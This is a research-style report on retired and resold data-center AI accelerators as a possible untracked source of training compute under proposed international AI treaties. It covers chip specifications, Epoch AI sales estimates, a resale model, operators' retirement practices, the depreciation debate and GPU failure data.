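# Retired and secondhand data-center accelerators as an untracked source of training compute

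## How an accelerator leaves service, and why a treaty would need to know

A data-center accelerator is a chip that performs thousands of AI calculations in parallel, mostly to multiply very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). AI developers use these chips for training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and for inference, or running the finished model. When the first owner no longer needs a chip, it can go to a second owner, a repair shop for parts, or a shredder.

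In recent years researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap the size of training runs, and most of those drafts depend on governments knowing where the chips are. Retired chips make this harder to know. No published study appears to measure directly how much training a covert program, one that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement, could carry out on hardware that earlier owners had discarded. Nor does any appear to measure directly whether a registry could keep track of a chip through resale, recycling and a claim that someone destroyed it. The indirect evidence comes from models of chip sales, operators' fleet records, the repair trade, smuggling prosecutions and the inventories that older arms treaties required.

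### From chip to cluster

An accelerator needs other hardware to work. A current server from Supermicro (2025) holds eight Nvidia B300 chips, two ordinary processors, storage drives, network cards and four power supplies. Fast links join the eight chips so closely that Nvidia (2020) advertised an earlier server as "a single gigantic GPU". Owners network servers into clusters, which range from a couple of machines at a university to more than 100,000 chips on one site. In some recent systems, the basic unit is a rack of 72 chips rather than a single server.

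Many of these chips come in two forms. The SXM version is a bare module that fits into a socket on a special board, and Nvidia has changed the socket with nearly every generation. The PCIe version is a card that fits an ordinary server slot and usually runs more slowly. Nvidia lists the SXM form of its H100 in servers of four or eight chips, and the PCIe form in servers of one to eight. Someone who buys loose SXM modules secondhand also has to find the right board.

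A floating-point operation (FLOP), the unit of computing work, is one addition or multiplication of two fractional numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second, usually given in trillions (TFLOP/s). That speed depends on how many bits each fractional number takes up, and chips are usually compared at 16 bits. Training never reaches peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. A training run's utilization is the share of peak speed it achieves.

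Nvidia's datasheet lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, but Nvidia notes in a footnote that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, about 989 TFLOP/s. This lower figure defines the H100-equivalent, the common measure for adding up chips of different ages.

| Chip (generation) | Launched | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Maximum power (W) | H100-equivalents |
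|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 21 | 16 | 300 | 0.02 |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 300–350 | 0.13 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 400 | 0.32 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 700 | 1 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,250 | 180–192 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

All figures are for SXM versions without sparsity. The table omits two later revisions. The H200 is an H100 with 141 GB of memory. The B300, which followed the B200 in 2025, has 288 GB, but Nvidia lists the same 16-bit speed for boards of eight B300s as for boards of eight B200s.

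### The ways out of a data center

A chip is retired when its owner takes it out of service, whether or not it still works. One reason to retire a chip early may be to make better use of limited electricity. In the table, an A100 delivers about 0.8 TFLOP/s per watt and a B200 about 2.25, so an operator with a fixed power supply can get nearly three times the arithmetic by replacing A100s with B200s. A government that wanted secrecy more than efficiency would care much less about that ratio. Old chips also keep earning money while customers will rent them, and in 2026 the large cloud companies are mostly keeping theirs. The reseller Exxact already classes the A100 and H100 as legacy products, but that reflects what new buyers order and is little evidence of what existing owners switch off.

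Before retiring a chip, an operator often moves it from training to lighter work such as inference, or rents it out at a lower price. The owner stays the same, but the chip may move to another building or even another country, and a record that listed only owners would not show the move.

Working chips reach new owners through sale. A company disposing of equipment commonly hires an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, which collects the machines, wipes the drives, tests the remaining hardware and resells it whole or as parts. Brokers may buy from that firm and resell to other brokers. Each handover adds a party whose records an inspector would need.

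Some machines are dismantled for parts. A server with a dead main board may still contain eight working accelerators, and a faulty accelerator can supply components to repair another. An inventory that lists only servers no longer shows where a chip is once a technician removes it.

In the last route, a recycler shreds the boards for their metals and gives the owner a certificate. Chips can still end up on the second route if somebody removes them before shredding. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) listed the places where a state might divert chips from a monitored stock, including the elimination facility itself, data centers, storage sites and the roads between them.

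### Why agreements count chips

Training a large model takes algorithms, data and computing hardware. People can copy algorithms and data in minutes, but the hardware is expensive and specialized, and a frontier training run needs thousands of chips at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would leave ordinary users alone. It divides verification into several tasks, including checking what declared chips are doing and establishing that nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, on which to break the rules.

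Looking for data centers would be simpler than tracking chips, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue against relying on it. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Twenty 5,000-chip sites hold 100,000 chips, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run across distant locations. Scher and Thiergart suppose that such a split might add 30 percent to the cost, which a state set on cheating could afford. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of satellite detection in the same range, judging it reliable above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and doubtful below that.

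A chip registry records which chips exist, where they are and who holds them, and is updated at each transfer. The unbroken record of holders is called the chain of custody. Under the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), every high-performance chip would enter the registry when it was made. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a record running from fabrication to destruction with the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material. A registry is plausible for new chips because very few factories can make them. It helps much less with a chip that left the factory in 2020, which would enter the registry only when somebody declared it or an inspector found it.

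Koopmanschap and Barten treat these existing chips as a separate problem, and they think it is the one most likely to defeat an agreement. They consider it manageable to keep new chips inside the system and to police the sites that inspectors already watch, even if a violation needs only a little hardware. But hidden capacity becomes harder to find as the amount needed for a violation falls, because a small facility looks like any other building.

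According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a census of existing chips could reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority in a limited number of large data centers. The paper adds that perfect coverage would be difficult, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, more than three-quarters, to the company that owns them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the building where the chips are kept may not be.

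When a large company resells its chips, they move from the well-documented group to the poorly documented one. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips spread among many small owners would be much harder to gather later, and recommends that states limit direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers toward renting from the cloud. A healthy secondhand market would work against that policy.

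### The yardsticks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful numerical limits. It is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and get approval for them, while smaller runs would have no oversight. The treaty would also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already existed when the agreement began.

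The main ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave room for improvements in training methods, and they describe all their figures as best guesses. No government has adopted the figures, but researchers working on verification still use them as a reference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, builds on the same draft.

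The draft also limits how much hardware anyone may hold without monitoring. A covered chip cluster is a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). Governments would have to declare every such cluster and open it to monitoring, and further rules would govern transfers and destruction. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by fast connections, or work on the same job. Under that wording, a pallet of unplugged accelerators in a broker's warehouse could be a covered cluster.

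Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the 16-H100 threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues chose that number based on how long a violation would take. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hundred H100s would reach 10^24 in 117 days, and a thousand in under 12 days. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by the tenth day of an agreement, but allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100.

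Old chips matter even if new production soon far outnumbers them, because, as Scher and colleagues write, "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". A thousand H100s are about one in twenty thousand of the chips in Epoch's count. If factories doubled the world's stock, a hidden thousand would be only one in forty thousand, but they would still finish a banned training run in 12 days.

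Under a fixed ceiling, everyone who complies stops at 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden run only has to pass that mark. The hidden chips' share of world compute would matter more if danger came only from the single best model, since whoever has the most compute tends to stay ahead. Better training methods also let old hardware produce more capable models. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a job that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. A fixed stock of ageing chips could therefore become more useful to a cheat until it wore out, unless the agreement also slowed research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to do.

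These measures do not quite fit older chips. Nvidia's datasheet lists no 8-bit floating-point mode for the A100, so the draft's timings do not apply to it. Fifty-one A100s match 16 H100s by the 16-bit measure, but at 50 percent utilization they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP instead of two. The memory limit is stricter for A100s: 17 of them with 80 GB each form a covered cluster, although together they have the computing power of only five or six H100s.

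Chips in holdings that don't exceed that limit can go untracked. Two eight-chip servers of 80 GB A100s have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, which is within the limit, so their owner could keep them undeclared. Five thousand A100s sold off in such pairs of servers would make more than three hundred undeclared holdings. Scher and colleagues would forbid owners to break up clusters to escape the rule, and would ask governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. They don't propose registering every individual chip, partly because they expect few to be missing once governments have catalogued the larger clusters.

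## Sales models: how much compute sits in older chips

The number of old accelerators that could reach new owners depends first on how many Nvidia sold, but Nvidia does not publish its sales by model. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which works them out from Nvidia's accounts.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and separates "compute", mostly accelerators and servers, from networking equipment. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, relying mainly on Nvidia executives' statements to investors, such as a remark that H100 revenue was "much higher than A100" by January 2023. To estimate how many chips were sold, it divides each model's revenue by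 an average price. In the third quarter of 2022, for example, about $2.6 billion of A100 sales at roughly $12,000 each comes to about 215,000 chips.

Price is the least certain input to this estimate. It comes from press reports and analysts' estimates, which put an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023. The same revenue implies 50% more chips at $10,000 than at $15,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue pays for other parts, such as processors and power supplies. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this.

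Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October of that year. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a coding error, found that its Hopper count now exceeded Nvidia's figure, and slightly raised its assumed prices to lower the count. The Hopper estimate therefore depends partly on Huang's figure, which makes the close match weaker evidence that the model is accurate. The 15 percent shortfall on Blackwell remains unexplained, and the A100 estimate has no company figure to check it against.

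The January 2026 estimates from Epoch AI cover Nvidia's sales from February 2022 to late October 2025. Summed over all quarters, they come to the following:

| Chip | Units sold (millions) | Range (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.90 | 0.69–1.16 | 0.28 |
| A800 | 0.12 | 0.09–0.16 | 0.04 |
| H100 and H200 | 4.31 | 3.6–5.1 | 4.31 |
| H800 | 0.12 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.12 |
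| H20 | 1.50 | 1.2–1.9 | 0.22 |
| B200 | 1.60 | 1.4–1.9 | 4.05 |
| B300 | 0.94 | 0.80–1.10 | 2.37 |

The A800, H800 and H20 are versions that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The low end of each range is the sum of the quarterly 5th percentiles, and the high end is the sum of the 95th. This makes the ranges too wide if the quarterly errors partly cancel, and about right if one wrong price skews every quarter in the same direction. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, so an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s here instead of 2.3 because the model uses the slightly faster version that Nvidia sells in racks.

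The table lists about a million A100s and A800s, but they have only the combined capacity of 320,000 H100s. Nvidia shipped more capacity than that in B200s in the last quarter of 2024, when the B200 had barely launched. Nvidia shipped 62 percent of the H100s and H200s in 2024. Whether owners retire chips after four years or seven, a large part of the Hopper generation will reach that age at about the same time.

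### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from all the large designers. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. The number of individual chips is also about 20 million, but this is a coincidence, since a new chip counts for more than one H100 and an old one for less.

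The total seems to have since grown to between 30 and 45 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a July estimate that about 60 large sites, some still under construction, represent 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million. Growth rates imply a similar or somewhat lower figure. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. Applying that rate to the 12 million H100-equivalents sold by the middle of 2025, or the 16 million sold by that September, gives 31 to 42 million a year later.

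All of these figures add up sales without subtracting chips that owners have since switched off. Epoch AI argues that the omission hardly matters because recent sales are much larger than old ones. That is right for the world total, but the sales data contain no direct information about retirement.

### Chips sold before 2022

The Nvidia estimates start in 2022, when better information becomes available. Nvidia began shipping A100s in June 2020, so the estimates omit the first 20 months of A100 sales. They also omit all V100s.

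Nvidia sold about 74,000 A100s a month in February and March 2022. If sales rose linearly from zero in June 2020 to that rate, the missing A100s number roughly 740,000, most of them sold in 2021. A slower start would lower this estimate and an early plateau would raise it, and it could easily be off by half. Including these chips brings the total for A100s and A800s to about 1.76 million, or 550,000 H100-equivalents.

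The calculations below leave out V100s because they matter less than A100s. Each V100 is worth 0.13 of an H100, so it would take about 2.2 million of them to match the A100s in the table. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a launch price of $5,700 for the P100, the V100's predecessor. Even at that price, 2.2 million V100s would have cost $12.5 billion, more than Nvidia's entire compute revenue in the fiscal year to January 2023, when the business had already grown considerably. The real number of V100s was probably well below 2.2 million, and a million of them would add only 130,000 H100-equivalents.

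### How much could reach resale

A stock-and-flow model turns sales into an estimate of secondhand supply. For each past year of sales, it multiplies five numbers and then adds up the years:

compute reaching resale in a year = units sold × share retired at that age × share resold × share working × H100-equivalents per chip

Nvidia sold about 800,000 A100s and A800s in 2022, and those chips are four years old in 2026. If owners retire 25 percent of chips at that age, they retire 200,000. If they resell half of those and 90 percent of the resold chips work, 90,000 working chips reach new owners. At 0.32 of an H100 each, they have the capacity of about 28,000 H100s.

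Only the sales figure and the conversion rate rest on data. The 50 percent for resale and the 90 percent for working chips are placeholders. For retirement, two schedules cover a wide range of possibilities:

- On the fast schedule, owners retire a quarter of each year's chips at each age from three to six. This matches the lifespan of three to six years that Epoch AI considers likely.
- On the slow schedule, they retire 5 percent at each age from three to six and 20 percent at each age from seven to ten.

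| Chips and year | Slow schedule (H100-equivalents resold) | Fast schedule (H100-equivalents resold) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800, 2026 | 12,500 | 62,000 |
| Hopper, 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Hopper, 2029 | 100,000 | 490,000 |
| Hopper, 2030 | 170,000 | 380,000 |
| Hopper, 2031 | 350,000 | 80,000 |
| Hopper, 2028–2031 together | 720,000 | 1,450,000 |

The Hopper rows cover H100s, H200s and H800s sold through October 2025. On either schedule, the flow of Hoppers in 2028 is eight times the flow of A100s in 2026, because Nvidia sold that much more Hopper capacity.

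By 2031, owners resell more chips per year on the slow schedule than on the fast one, the reverse of earlier years. On the fast schedule, owners have retired most Hoppers by then, including about 540,000 H100-equivalents that they would have resold before 2028. On the slow schedule, annual resales are still rising and peak at about 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2032. Both schedules end with about 2 million H100-equivalents resold, because the total depends on the share that owners resell, and retirement age changes only the timing.

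The effect of each input shows up if one changes it alone, starting from the slow schedule's 100,000 H100-equivalents of Hoppers in 2028:

| Input | Range tried | Hopper compute resold in 2028 | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement schedule | Slow to fast | 100,000–500,000 | 5 |
| Share resold | 20–80 percent | 40,000–160,000 | 4 |
| Units sold | 5th–95th percentile | 84,000–118,000 | 1.4 |
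| Share working | 80–95 percent | 88,000–105,000 | 1.2 |

The retirement schedule affects the estimate for any single year more than any other input does. It doesn't change the total over a generation's whole life, which depends most on the share of chips resold. Better sales figures would help little, because the number of Hoppers Nvidia sold is much less uncertain than what owners do with them. The share of chips still working would matter more if old chips failed much more often than these numbers allow, because the model applies the same rate at every age.

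### Which schedule fits the market

Conditions in 2026 favor the slow schedule. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast companies can add computing power. Epoch AI notes that hourly GPU rental prices have risen about 30 percent this year, which gives owners a good reason to keep old machines running. Nvidia told investors on an earnings call in late 2025 that its installed chips, including Ampere, were "fully utilized", according to AlphaStreet's transcript. This statement deserves less weight because Nvidia benefits when buyers believe that its chips hold their value.

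Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If two or three of them retired their Hoppers in the same year to free electricity for newer chips, the flow of secondhand chips could jump from the figure in the slow column toward the one in the fast column. But the flow would stay small if they shredded everything they retired, however early they did it.

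If the placeholder values are even roughly right, a covert program could find enough chips even under the slow schedule. A cluster of a thousand H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's threshold for the earliest monitoring, would take about 3,200 A100s, or 8 percent of the working A100s resold in 2026 under that schedule. By 2028, a thousand H100s would be 1 percent of the year's resold Hopper capacity. The difficulty would be gathering the chips from many sellers without anyone noticing, and perhaps moving them abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so most of these chips will be in the United States when they are first resold.

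The model probably understates what will be for sale around 2030 because it omits H20s, Hoppers sold after October 2025, and AMD's accelerators, which had a combined capacity of about a million H100-equivalents in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. The largest omission is Blackwell. On the fast schedule, the Blackwell chips that Nvidia sold by October 2025 would add 720,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, more than all the Hoppers that year. But most of them are in 72-chip racks, which may be harder to sell in small lots than eight-chip servers.

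Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If owners keep retiring and reselling chips at the same ages and rates, secondhand supply will grow at a similar pace, delayed by the number of years the chips stay in service.

### Chips that their designers keep

Nvidia sells to any buyer that export rules allow, while Google and Amazon mostly install the chips they design in their own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs totaled about 3.1 million H100-equivalents by early November 2025, more than five times the capacity of all A100s and A800s. Amazon has disclosed 1.4 million chips of its main AI accelerator, Trainium2, which add a little under a million H100-equivalents. Until recently, these counts were quite uncertain. Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from satellite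 images and other clues about data centers, and cut that number in March 2026 after Amazon's disclosure.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips largely stay out of the resale market because they rarely change owners. An outside AI developer that uses them usually rents time on machines that Google or Amazon still owns. Until 2026, Google was the only direct customer for TPUs. A retired TPU would also have few buyers, since it needs matching boards, network links and software that secondhand dealers do not stock. This makes the chips easier for a registry to track, because one company can account for each chip from delivery to disposal, provided that inspectors can trust its records.

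Outside sales have begun to change that. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell TPU systems to several customers, including Anthropic, which wanted at least a million TPUs. By September 2026 Broadcom, which produces TPUs with Google, was shipping the current model, Ironwood, for Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's computing capacity. Google keeps ownership of some of this capacity. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes a further 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 as "access" to TPU capacity, which could mean renting.

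Google's sales of TPUs to outside customers will have little effect on resale for the next few years. TPUs delivered in 2026 turn three in 2029 and seven in 2033, so even the fast schedule releases none of them before 2029. After that, the assumption that TPUs stay with Google will be wrong for a growing share of the stock.

Financing may also affect when chips are resold. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, closed a first $35 billion round of financing in June for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment. If that site uses only Ironwood chips and draws about twice as much power as the chips alone, it would hold roughly 520,000 TPUs, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI notes that AI data centers sometimes serve as collateral for loans. A lender that took over such a site after a default would have a strong reason to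 sell the hardware, possibly years before it wore out.

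## Operators' records: when chips are retired and whether they still work

The secondhand supply in any year depends mostly on when owners dispose of their chips, and arguments about how long a chip lasts often mix up three measures. A chip's physical life ends when it stops working. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to switch it off or replace it with something newer. Its accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase cost. As Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the same $40,000 chip costs a company $10,000 a year on a four-year accounting life and $5,000 a year on an eight-year one.

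The large cloud companies had settled on accounting lives of about six years by 2023, according to theCUBE Research, although Amazon uses five years for servers and Microsoft publishes only a range of two to six. Companies can keep using a machine after that period ends. Accounting lives probably have a mild effect on when companies retire chips, because a company that sells a chip for less than its remaining book value must report a loss.

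### What operators have done with old chips

In February 2026 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, said at a Cisco conference that AWS had never retired an A100 unless it failed. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) gives the fullest quotation. gentic.news' *AWS Never Retired an A100 Server, CEO Says Amid Chip Shortage* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AWS was "completely sold out" of A100 servers. AI systems wrote both articles, but they agree on the substance. Garman explained that demand exceeds supply, and that some scientific customers need high-precision arithmetic that chipmakers have given up in newer chips for AI speed.

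AWS began renting out A100s in 2020, so its oldest were a little over five years old when Garman spoke. AWS would already have retired at least half of those oldest chips if it followed the sales model's fast schedule. Garman's remark is therefore strong evidence against that schedule, at least for A100s at the largest cloud company. It only weakly supports the slow schedule, because that schedule puts 80 percent of retirements at ages seven to ten and no A100 is that old yet.

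Mike Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, told investors in August 2026 that the company had signed an A100 contract running into 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). That is nine years after the A100's launch, though CoreWeave may have bought its own chips later. Intrator had earlier said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave rented them to a new customer at 95 percent of the original price. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites Google's infrastructure chief as saying in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization.

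Like Nvidia, these companies have an interest in making old chips look valuable. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, raises the possibility that AWS replaces failed A100s from a backlog of unused ones. But Goedecke points out that executives rarely lie outright about concrete technical facts, and CoreWeave has a contract into 2029 that it could break only at some cost.

Clouds have withdrawn older generations. Zeoli gives these dates:

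- The K80, a predecessor of the P100, left Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure about seven years after launch.
- Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, eight years after launch.
- Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, a chip from 2016, on September 21, 2026.

Zeoli concludes that chips last seven to nine years and that none of these were retired because they had stopped working. But the dates probably overstate the age of a typical retired chip. They run from a model's launch to the withdrawal of the last machines, while cloud providers keep buying a model for years after launch and may retire many machines before the last ones. A V100 that Azure bought in 2019 would have been only six years old when Azure withdrew it. The most likely retirement pattern therefore lies between the two schedules, closer to the slow one.

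A cloud provider's rental menu also doesn't show where withdrawn chips go. The security firm Trail of Bits tried to find out for *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024), but nobody it asked could say what became of ten-year-old server GPUs. Providers may keep some withdrawn chips for internal work. Rajgopal says Meta, one of the five largest owners, never sells its chips.

Operators can also retire a chip because new software no longer supports it. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from version 13 of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. That matters to a cloud provider whose customers want current tools, but a covert program could keep using an older version.

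### Why owners keep them

An owner who has paid for a chip will keep running it as long as the rent exceeds the running cost, unless the owner needs its space and power for a better one. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, mostly for data-center space, and rents for $1.02 to $1.58. AWS charged $4.10 in 2020, so the rent has fallen by about 18 percent a year, but it is still roughly three times the running cost.

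The same estimates suggest why few H100s are for sale. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned about $50,000 after running costs in its first two years. At current contract rates, it would earn another $12,000 a year in years four to six. An owner who expects that income has little reason to accept much less than $36,000 for a three-year-old chip. Rents would have to hold steady for three years for the chip to earn that much, and the A100's history suggests that they won't, so a more cautious owner would accept less.

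SiliconANGLE estimates that a chip is usually used for training in its first one or two years, for inference in years three and four, and for less demanding jobs after that. Each move to lighter work gives the owner another reason to keep the chip.

The A100s may be a poor guide to what happens to the Hoppers. Going by the sales estimates above, all the A100s and A800s Nvidia sold draw about 0.7 gigawatts at full power, and the Hoppers draw about 3.1. Garman said that AWS alone had added nearly 4 gigawatts of capacity in a year. Switching off every A100 would therefore free only a small part of the power the large clouds need, but the Hoppers draw enough to make a significant difference. The companies have also rarely had to retire chips on this scale. Zeoli calculates that in a fleet growing by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of the chips are no more than two years old.

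### The dispute over depreciation

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large technology companies of overstating their profits by assuming that chips last too long. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). His argument was about the chips' economic life, which he put at two to three years, compared with the five or six in the companies' accounts (박, 2026, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*).

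A similar figure for how long the chips physically last has circulated since 2024, when Tom's Hardware reported that data-center GPUs might survive only one to three years. Goedecke traced this to an anonymous investor's Twitter post quoting an unnamed Google architect. The quotation probably came from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews. The quotation includes no failure counts, and the fleet records below contradict it.

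Nvidia answered Burry by pointing to the secondhand market, where buyers use old training chips for inference and scientific computing. In CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), the Princeton lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar found that answer unconvincing. He argued that used chips have too few buyers to absorb the number Nvidia now sells, and that a new generation every year or so keeps lowering the price of the previous one. He cited a fall in H100 rents from over $8 an hour to between $2 and $2.50. Buyers also need power, cooling, networking and expertise, so the firms able to use old chips are largely those that want to get rid of them.

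His weakest claim is that rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. The rents he gives, $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, are several times Zeoli's estimate of what either chip costs to run. He was also writing near the bottom of the market. One-year H100 contracts fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and were back at $2.35 by March 2026. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, concludes that the rents customers now pay for older chips count against Burry.

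Burry's critics also offer reasons for the continuing demand. The research firm Alpine Macro, which Ma quotes, argued that better software had made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch, that more chips can often substitute for better ones in inference, and that buyers in China would take older chips even through the black market. Rajgopal accepts that old chips still work but denies that this proves the accounting right, since a company could use its chips fully and still earn too little on them.

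For a chip registry, the retirement dates that each position implies matter more than the accounting. If economic life is two to three years, the Hoppers that Nvidia shipped in 2024 should be leaving service in 2026 and 2027. There is no visible sign of retirements on that scale, and rising rents suggest that the chips are staying in service. If Burry's critics are right, most of those Hoppers will stay in service until 2030 or later. If Kshirsagar is right that the market would have too many sellers and too few buyers, chips would be sold cheaply in large lots. The lack of power and cooling that he says limits buyers would not stop a government that could build its own site.

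### Errors are not dead chips

The most quoted figure on GPU reliability comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, including 419 unexpected ones, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Zeoli counts 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. At that rate, the two together would cause about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips, which many people have repeated as a 9 percent annual failure rate.

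Meta counted stopped jobs, though, and a job seldom stops because a chip has permanently failed. All the chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in one can halt the other 16,383. Often the operator resets the machine and the chip works again.

Logs from other operators also show that a recorded failure usually doesn't mean a dead chip. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That is about four failures per GPU, yet the system spent 97 percent of its time training productively. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, produced about 250,000 GPU failure logs in 2020, or about nine for each of its 27,756 V100s.

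The best source on actual replacements is *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). Cui, Ranjan and colleagues collected error logs and the record of replaced chips from Delta, a machine for academic researchers at the University of Illinois.

| Delta | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
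| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95 percent statistical range | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–3.0% |

The last two rows are calculated from the counts above them, and the ranges are wide because there were only six replacements. The A100s logged about 3,700 critical errors for every chip that Delta's engineers replaced.

Cui and colleagues explain how a chip survives most memory faults. The memory corrects single-bit errors automatically. When the chip finds an error it cannot correct, it marks the faulty row and substitutes a spare at the next reset. If there is no spare, the chip can shut down just the program using the bad memory. On Delta's H100s, these measures limited the damage in 92 percent of cases. Delta lost four A100s, which had failed to start up, and two H100s, which had memory faults they could not work around.

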